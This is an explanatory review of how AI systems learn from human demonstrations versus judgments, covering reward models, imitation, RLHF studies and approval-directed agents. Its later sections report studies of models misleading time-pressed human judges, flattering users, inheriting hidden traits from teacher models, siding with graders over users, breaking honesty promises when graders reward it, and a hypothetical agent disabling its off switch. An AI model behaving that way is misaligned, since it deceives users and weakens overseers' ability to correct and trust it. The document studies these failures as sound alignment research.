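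How hard it is to check candidate solutions still matters for training, because reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of them and each must be judged. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training when people agree on what a good solution is and when checking takes seconds, works on many solutions at once and closely tracks their quality. It also helps if solutions can receive different grades instead of only passing or failing. The diet is poorly suited to training because checking whether it works takes several years.

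Even a clear outcome can be a poor guide to the quality of someone's work. Suppose 100 workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, finding out whose part was faulty could be a large project of its own. A reward based on the outcome would penalize all 100 workers, though 99 of them may have done their jobs properly.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a math competition and a good set of tests for a program. Chandak and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps models judge answers to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They compared the models' verdicts with those of a reliable checking program, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and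 0.98 with it. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the correct answer.

An answer key is a kind of demonstration, since someone had to produce the correct answers, and it makes later answers easier to judge. This works best when each question has one correct answer, because an essay can be as good as the one in the key without matching it.

Some tasks are hard to prepare because nobody can write down what success means. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values can't turn that goal into a test, even with unlimited computing power. Leike's smartphone example avoids the problem because the goal is only to find the phone the buyer would prefer. The buyer can judge that in the shop but may regret the choice a year later.

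### Facts that models can recognize but not recall

Researchers have also measured whether language models are better at judging results or producing them. Peter West and colleagues suggested in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models may not understand what they can create. The models they tested are now obsolete, and more recent results vary with the task.

Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models were about as good at verifying answers as at producing them on MMLU-Pro and MATH, with smaller models doing worse at verifying. But to pass their strict verification test, a model had to accept the correct option and reject every wrong one, seeing each separately. With ten options, a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would pass on only about 60% of questions (0.95¹⁰) if its errors were independent. Models may therefore be considerably better at judging single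 answers than these results suggest.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the gap between recognizing and recalling facts develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

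The pattern changed when Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, and confirmed it when asked whether it was correct, but they still tended to confirm the old answer too. They could therefore produce the updated answer but not reliably judge whether an answer was right. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which never stated that the old answers were wrong. Most real updates also leave this out. For example, an article about a new prime minister doesn't usually list the people who no longer hold the office.

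Commercial models show a milder form of this confusion. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models whether a song held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the position in a neighboring week than a song picked at random from the top ten.

GPT 5.4 is good at both recalling and recognizing well-known facts. A gap between the two appears for facts with less coverage, such as the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of these scores correctly. When it judged a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%.

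However, the difference between 50% and 84% overstates the gap. A game has only one final score, so a model could judge a proposed score by recalling the real one and comparing the two. It would then accept about 50% of correct scores and reject nearly all wrong ones, for an average of about 75%. Only the remaining 9 points require an ability to recognize scores the model can't recall.

Recognition is still useful in a dispute. Two people might remember different scores for the same game, one of them correctly, and ask GPT 5.4 whether each score is right. If its verdicts are independent, it accepts the correct score and rejects the wrong one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither.

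### Stories and checklists

Creative writing has no single correct answer, so a model can't judge a story by writing its own and comparing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that models could still judge stories well enough to improve on their usual writing. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

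Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that judging stories is easier than writing them, but their definition of the gap is easy to meet. A model meets it if the stories it picks are better on average than a story it writes in one attempt, so a judge only slightly more accurate than chance could qualify. The result does show that the model's judgments contain useful information, which is enough for training.

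The training worked only if the judge's criteria kept changing. With a fixed checklist, the model learned to satisfy the judge's criteria and its reward rose steadily, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Motwani and colleagues therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half the total weight. They also had the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compare pairs of stories instead of scoring them one at a time.

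With these changes, Qwen3-4B kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, which GPT-5.2 judges, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed checklist. A judge that can choose well among ordinary stories can become unreliable when a model is trained to maximize its scores.

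### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, the kind of work Leike hopes to automate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers found the task hard too. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that they made after discussion and felt strongly confident about. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and estimated human accuracy on these pairs is 77%.

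Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, the most of any model. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, including some of the best at other tasks. With only 92 pairs, one standard deviation for a model that guesses is about 5 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different research questions. When both proposals responded to the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

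The comparison with humans is rough. The 77% figure comes from giving each proposal in a pair to a randomly chosen researcher and comparing the two scores, so the scores may come from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs allowed this comparison. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might have improved both the researchers' judgments and Fable 5's.

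The test also measures agreement with experts rather than the value of the research, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. It didn't compare judging proposals with writing good ones, so it doesn't show that judging is harder. But it does make Leike's claim about alignment research harder to apply to proposals. Leike was thinking of research whose flaws a person could confirm once someone pointed them out. A proposal is more like Wei's diet, because its main flaw may be that the idea won't work, and confirming that can require doing the research.

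AI agents have done better on safety research when they could measure the results. Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce known failures in AI models, such as deception, and score each method on safety tests. Their best method against deception worked better than ideas from experienced researchers.

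## People as demonstrators and as judges: measured comparisons

One demonstration may convey as much as many judgments, even when a task is easier to judge than to perform, so several groups have measured how much a machine learns from each kind of feedback. In their experiments, judgments helped most when people couldn't perform the task well, and demonstrations when the machine's attempts were so far from the goal that judging them conveyed little.

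### What one demonstration or comparison can convey

Suppose a driver can brake, hold speed or accelerate at each of the 100 steps of a merge. The driver can then merge in 3¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so one demonstration conveys up to 158 bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The useful amount is far smaller, because consecutive decisions are usually alike and some are mistakes.

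A choice between two merges conveys at most one bit. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, calculate the expected amount as

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward),

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's true reward, because people don't always pick the option they prefer.

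For example, suppose a car's software assigns equal probability to its owner wanting to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour. If the owner picks the preferred speed 90% of the time, the answer conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. But if the car shows merges at 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, the owner can't tell them apart, and the answer conveys almost nothing. An earlier method scored questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, so a choice between two identical merges was rated ideal. In tests with two simulators and a real robot arm, people found questions chosen by the formula above easier to answer.

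Comparisons make up for some of this by being quick. In one early experiment, people took three to five seconds for each, which allows 720 to 1,200 an hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour.

A judge only needs to recognize good behavior, while a demonstrator needs the skill and the controls to produce it. Even skilled demonstrators may not demonstrate the behavior they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

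### Turning choices into a reward

Reward models normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a choice formula from 1952. It works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose the reward model currently gives clip A a total reward of 5 and clip B a total reward of 3. If β, the measure of how reliably people choose, is 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 88%. The log loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. Totals of 105 and 103 would give the same prediction, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

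A single careless answer can produce a large loss under this formula. If the totals differ by 10, the chance of the less likely choice is about 1 in 22,000, and the loss when someone clicks it by mistake is 10. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

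### A backflip and nine Atari games

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person would struggle to control its joints well enough to demonstrate the movement, and it isn't clear how to write a reward for it. The researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons in less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

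The researchers judged the backflips themselves but hired contractors to judge most of the standard tasks, whose true rewards were known. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. On those games, training on human judgments often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer judgments from a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip.

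People had to keep giving judgments during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. People's comparisons were also more consistent than their scores, although in Atari neither form of feedback was reliably better for training.

These experiments showed that judging can work without any demonstrations, but they didn't compare the two. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues compared them on nine Atari games. The agent first learned to copy demonstrations by a professional game tester, then trained with a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. By the paper's main count, this beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, though its detailed results show it doing so in every game except Private Eye. The agent surpassed human play in Pong and Enduro,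 a racing game.

Part of this advantage came from practice, since the imitation agent learned only from recordings while the other agents also had 50 million steps of play. A fairer test of the demonstrations compares agents with and without them that all practiced on a reward learned from comparisons. Without demonstrations, these agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player must do many things right before scoring. Random play rarely gets that far, so the judge had little good behavior to choose. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations did better than 6,800 comparisons alone.

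Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and even a fifth of the demonstrations, often a single game, helped considerably. But in Enduro, demonstrations made the result worse because the demonstrator played relatively poorly.

A program with access to the game score made most of the judgments in this study. When contractors judged instead, the results were better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Analysis of the labels showed that the human judge favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it trapped agents in repetitive, unproductive behavior. In Enduro, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues had found that the agent learned faster because contractors rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. Rewarding signs of progress can therefore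 help or harm, depending on whether the agent can earn the reward without making progress.

These experiments are now history, and their agents were tiny by current standards. But RLHF for language models still follows the same basic procedure.

### Four emails against 500 comparisons

Language models can already write fluent emails, so the difficulty is conveying how a particular person writes. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that learns this from fewer than ten examples.

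DITTO turns the examples into comparisons without asking anyone to judge. It first fine-tunes the model briefly on the user's texts. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes the user would prefer their own text to any of these answers. It trains the model on these pairs with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and repeats the process with fresh answers. A tenth of the pairs compare answers from a later version of the model with answers from an earlier one, on the assumption that the model is improving.

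In a test with seven texts from each of 20 authors, GPT-4 judged which method's writing sounded more like the author's. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, and its margin over plain fine-tuning was about 12 percentage points. In a second test, 16 people each supplied four emails and then judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, and fine-tuning won 56%.

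Shaikh and colleagues compared demonstrations with judgments directly. One of them wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, the model that DITTO started from. Training on those 500 judgments did not bring the model closer to DITTO's results. Judgments did help when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations, but the researchers estimate that matching DITTO would still take more than 500 of them.

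The original pairs were uninformative because neither answer resembled what the user would write. Suppose a user writes two-line emails with no greeting, and the model offers two long ones that both open with "I hope this email finds you well." The user can prefer one of them, but that choice doesn't reveal that they want a short email with no greeting, and neither would more pairs of the same kind. A single email written by the user shows both preferences.

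Another important limitation, besides the single participant, is that DITTO generated new answers as the model changed, while the 500 human judgments covered a fixed set of pairs. In a separate test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57% when it generated all its answers at the start. Some of its lead over the judgments may therefore come from fresh comparisons rather than the demonstrations. A fairer test would let the user judge new pairs after each round of training, as Christiano and colleagues did with the backflip.

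The demonstrations in the 16-person test were also easier to produce than text written from scratch, because participants could start from a draft by GPT-4 and edit it. They typically changed nearly half of the text. A person editing a draft can recognize the parts that are already right and write only the rest. With most robots, a demonstrator has no draft to edit and has to perform the whole movement.

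### Demonstrate first, then answer questions

Palan and colleagues proposed DemPref, a method that uses both kinds of feedback. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot hand's distance from its goal and its height above the table. After the demonstration, the person repeatedly picks the better of two trajectories, and DemPref chooses each pair so that the answer should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

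In simulation, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons alone were needed to learn the reward as accurately as from one demonstration and ten comparisons.

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

Three demonstrations gave worse results than one on the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. Several poor demonstrations led the method to assign high confidence to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

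Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each participant trained the arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Participants used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and inverse RL, with five demonstrations. They judged that the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

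The researchers had chosen these amounts of feedback because a simulated user taught the reward about equally well with either. The gap therefore probably comes from something the simulation left out, most likely the difficulty many people had steering the arm with a keyboard. Inverse RL also tended to learn too strong an aversion to the obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer, some of the robots trained this way didn't try to reach the goal.

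However, participants didn't rate DemPref as easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, or about 11 minutes for all 15. One participant also found the comparison questions hard to understand. Since nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, the study can't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

Bıyık and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for starting with demonstrations. A demonstration conveys the same information whether it comes first or last, because the person chooses it regardless of what the robot already knows. But the robot can choose better questions after seeing a demonstration. Starting with demonstrations should therefore yield at least as much information as starting with questions.

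This argument is sound for one question but less secure for a series, because choosing the most informative question at each step doesn't always produce the most informative series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no general guarantee. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better on four tasks, but only slightly. Leaving out the demonstration worsened the results much more than using it late, especially when there were few comparisons.

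A program doesn't have to learn from feedback in the order people give it. Training often starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons to adjust what the program learned, but this second stage may erase some of what the demonstrations taught. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, fit one reward to all the feedback at once. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent does, and a deliberately bad one as worse. With limited feedback, it did better than training in two stages, and mixing types of feedback was often better than relying on one. However, programs generated all the feedback, so the experiments don't capture the effort and mistakes of real demonstrators and judges.

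### How instructions change the judgments

Researchers who apply the Bradley-Terry model to clips usually assume that people judge each clip by its total reward, but people may instead judge how good the decisions in it were. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

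Suppose the vehicle in clip A moves three steps away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it moves three steps toward the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who counts points picks A 88% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle six moves farther from the destination than B, so A is 4 points worse overall, and someone who judges the decisions picks B 98% of the time. A reward model built on the assumption that this person is counting points will learn from the choice of B that coins are worth less than they are.

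Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the same point values so that everyone had the same goal. They then tried to influence how some groups judged, and compared each of those groups with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward counting points | Shift toward judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score for each clip | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
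| Trained people to use that score | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be reliable |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about the quality of the decisions. In a version of the game involving chance, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with. They meant this to draw attention to the expected result, but it significantly shifted answers toward judging the decisions.

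The effects of wording are uncertain because there were so few participants, but training and displayed scores had strong effects. Developers can use both to make people's judgments fit the formula in their algorithm. But a closer fit doesn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to count points did so more consistently, yet the reward learned from their choices produced worse behavior than the reward learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the counting model, which can leave the true reward undetermined.

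When people judge single answers from a language model, there is only one step to judge, so the difference between counting points and judging decisions mostly disappears. Other factors can still affect their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training an AI system, and others in which people varied in how they interpreted instructions to favor helpful, harmless and honest answers. Neither effect requires deception, though capable models can also mislead their judges.

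### Equal numbers and equal time

One demonstration and one comparison take very different amounts of time, so comparing their counts can be misleading. The Beamrider demonstrations in Ibarz and colleagues' study contain about three quarters of an hour of play. At three to five seconds each, 6,800 comparisons would take roughly six to nine hours. Shaikh and colleagues compared four emails with 500 judgments but didn't report the time for either. At 20 seconds each, 500 judgments would take almost three hours, probably much longer than it takes to write four emails. None of these experiments gave demonstrators and judges equal time and compared the results.

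Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, did measure time, but they compared choices between two robot trajectories with verbal comments on one. A person watches a trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". The comment names the feature that matters, whereas a choice leaves the learner to infer it. In user studies, learning from comments was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from choices, and people rated the results 23.9% higher on average. Choosing which trajectory to show next, instead of picking one at random, raised the ratings by another 8.3%.

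Before the robot can use these comments, a model has to learn what the words mean from a dataset in which other people have described how pairs of trajectories differ. The user also has to be able to say what is wrong, which is easier when the problem is a robot's speed than when it is a writing style. In Shaikh and colleagues' 16-person test, GPT-4 won 47% of its comparisons when participants wrote their own instructions for it and 52% when it saw their example emails instead. Each percentage comes from about 128 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

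## Demonstration or judgment for systems more capable than their supervisors

The people in the experiments above could recognize a good backflip or email. But when an AI system is better at a task than all of its supervisors, none of them can demonstrate the best behavior it is capable of, and they may also misjudge that behavior. Researchers who favor demonstration for these systems mainly value its safety, while those who favor judgment argue that it can achieve more.

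### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Unlike a system trained with RLHF, an imitator has no score to exploit. If it copies people well, it does harmful things about as rarely as they do, including ones nobody thought to forbid.

Earlier guarantees for imitation assume that the task restarts, so a crashed car is replaced by a new one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. It gives the example of imitating a sales representative who emails potential clients, where nobody can restart a damaged relationship.

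Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each one as it watches. At every step it considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives. Suppose three models of a driver are left:

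| | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.2, and lets the driver choose with the remaining 0.2. If even one leading model gave acceleration zero probability here, the imitator would never accelerate by itself in this situation. As demonstrations rule out wrong models, the remaining ones agree more, and the imitator lets the driver choose less often.

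Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks toward zero, and that if the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. Nobody has to list the bad events in advance or put a limit on how bad they can be.

In a simulated test, the demonstrator worked at a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it requested help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit.

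The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. One theorem limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If the models start out equally likely, the limit in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although asking at every step would bring the sum to only 32,768. The theorem on unlikely events gives a limit below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

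Both theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in many settings, and they give no general advice on choosing α. Their work is stronger evidence for cautious imitation in a world without restarts than for the safety of any particular imitator.

### The limits of copying people

Training a system to imitate people does little to make it much better than they are. It can still surpass them somewhat, because a program can work faster and avoid mistakes that people make only some of the time. Suppose 60% of chess players would find the right move in a position, and the rest would choose various wrong ones. A program that always plays the most common move would get that position right every time. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,000. It played at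 around 1,500 when they made it favor its most probable moves.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most people share. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around popular misconceptions, larger models tended to give fewer truthful answers, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. OpenAI's GPT-4 later improved considerably on this test after RLHF, so judgments corrected some of the mistakes the model had learned by copying.

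Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 backflip study, raised a different objection in the essay *Against Mimicry*. An imitator may be unable to do everything the demonstrator does, and copying only part of a skilled performance can be worse than doing something less ambitious. Suppose an expert driver accelerates into a small gap and then brakes at exactly the right moment. A car with slower reactions can copy the acceleration but not the braking. It should wait for a larger gap, but it can't learn to do so by imitating an expert who never waits. A judge who watched the car try both would prefer waiting.

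This objection still matters for systems that are better than people overall, since they can be worse than people at particular parts of a task. It also suggests that "behavior stays near what people do" is ambiguous, because it could refer to actions or to their results. The car's actions stay close to the expert's until the moment of braking, but they lead to different results.

### When the demonstrator is another model

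Developers often train models on answers written by other models because human demonstrations are expensive. For tasks that people can't do, an AI model may be the only demonstrator. Training on its demonstrations can pass its traits to the new model, even when nobody can see those traits in the demonstrations.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, a developer instructs a "teacher" model to love wolves and has it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes everything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the sequences without seeing the instruction, and then becomes more likely to name the wolf as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, but found no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

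A rough explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for animals and numbers, so a teacher's preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same initial parameters as the teacher can match those numbers by changing its parameters in a similar way, which also affects what it writes about wolves.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how many parameters it has. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves after Qwen2.5 7B trained on 10,000 sequences, compared with 8.9% before training:

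| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction at the start of each conversation. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 19.9% when the prompt used in testing named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and to 12.9% with an empty prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

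Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, since many developers use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method isn't public. Still, a developer worried about subliminal learning can take demonstrations from a different base model or train all the parameters. It is harder to know whether the demonstrator is good enough to copy, and if its work is too difficult for people to assess, copying it doesn't avoid the need for judgment.

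### Acting on approval

Christiano proposed an alternative in 2014 called approval-directed agents. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Unlike an imitator, Arthur can take an action that Hugh would never have thought of, as long as Hugh would approve of it on reflection. In the merging example, Arthur waits for the larger gap. Arthur also differs from a standard reinforcement learning agent, which might disable its off switch if this led to more reward later. Arthur would disable the switch only if Hugh approved, so later benefits matter only to the extent that Hugh considers them.

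This relies heavily on Hugh's ratings. Critics of approval make a counting argument about AI safety research proposals. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ proposals would convince a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A system that picks a convincing proposal at random has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. More selection for convincingness doesn't help, because all of these proposals are already convincing.

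Human researchers face the same reviewers, but they usually try to be right, and reviewers benefit from that honesty without having to check for it. A system that learns by copying how researchers work might inherit some of it. Training for approval rewards honesty only when a reviewer can tell whether the work is honest.

Defenders of approval reply that the argument would also rule out human proposals, since convincing but wrong ones outnumber correct ones however clever the author is. They think the number of possible proposals matters less than how hard each kind is to produce. Fooling someone who spends ten minutes on a proposal is probably easier than solving the problem, but fooling well-informed critics for weeks may be harder than doing good work. And if reviewers can ask for another proposal, they only have to avoid accepting a bad one. Some defenders doubt that people could meet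 even this standard without help, and base their case on reviewers who have AI assistants.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) seemed to confirm the critics' fear. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task.

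Researchers who reviewed the code in 2025 disputed this result. They reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The original study is therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF, but it shows that people with little time can fail to notice when answers become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

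In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably weakened other rewards that limited flattery. OpenAI noticed the problem because flattery is easy to see. A proof or security review with a subtle error might get just as many approving ratings, and the error might go unnoticed for much longer.

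### Models that side with their grader

Training on judgments, or on a program's checks, can also teach a model to think about what its grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. In a well-known experiment, a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by going in circles, but it had no concept of a reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on unit tests because it expects a grader to notice. Such a model might cheat if it thought that nobody would check.

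When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intent is hard to tell apart from one that does what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a conflict between the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so there was no behavior to imitate.

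The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = logit R(grader rewards f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(grader rewards the opposite, users prefer f)

Here R is the share of programs written in style f, and logit R = log[R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferred style over the users'. The documents must describe both the grader and the users because, if they described only the grader, the model might infer that users want the same style and write in it to please them.

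They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty, a more serious matter than coding style. The model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

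| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before training on any documents, so most of its change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In this test, a model that seeks reward was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Both versions mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests of reward-seeking, so someone reading the reasoning might have missed much of the change.

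Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The original version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 points toward the grader's preferences, and a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards shifted 86 points.

These results cover coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some difference between the documents favored the grader. The results also may not apply to every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The replication was a project for a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning differed from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce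 reward-seeking.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should become dominant. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own best habit. Training strengthens each habit on only one kind of task, but working out what the grader rewards and then doing it can help on all 1,000. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common.

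If varied training encourages reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because varied training is also the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson. For example, if a model learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, a developer would add levels where the coin is on the left. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards does well on the new levels too.

A trait can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, then

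change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

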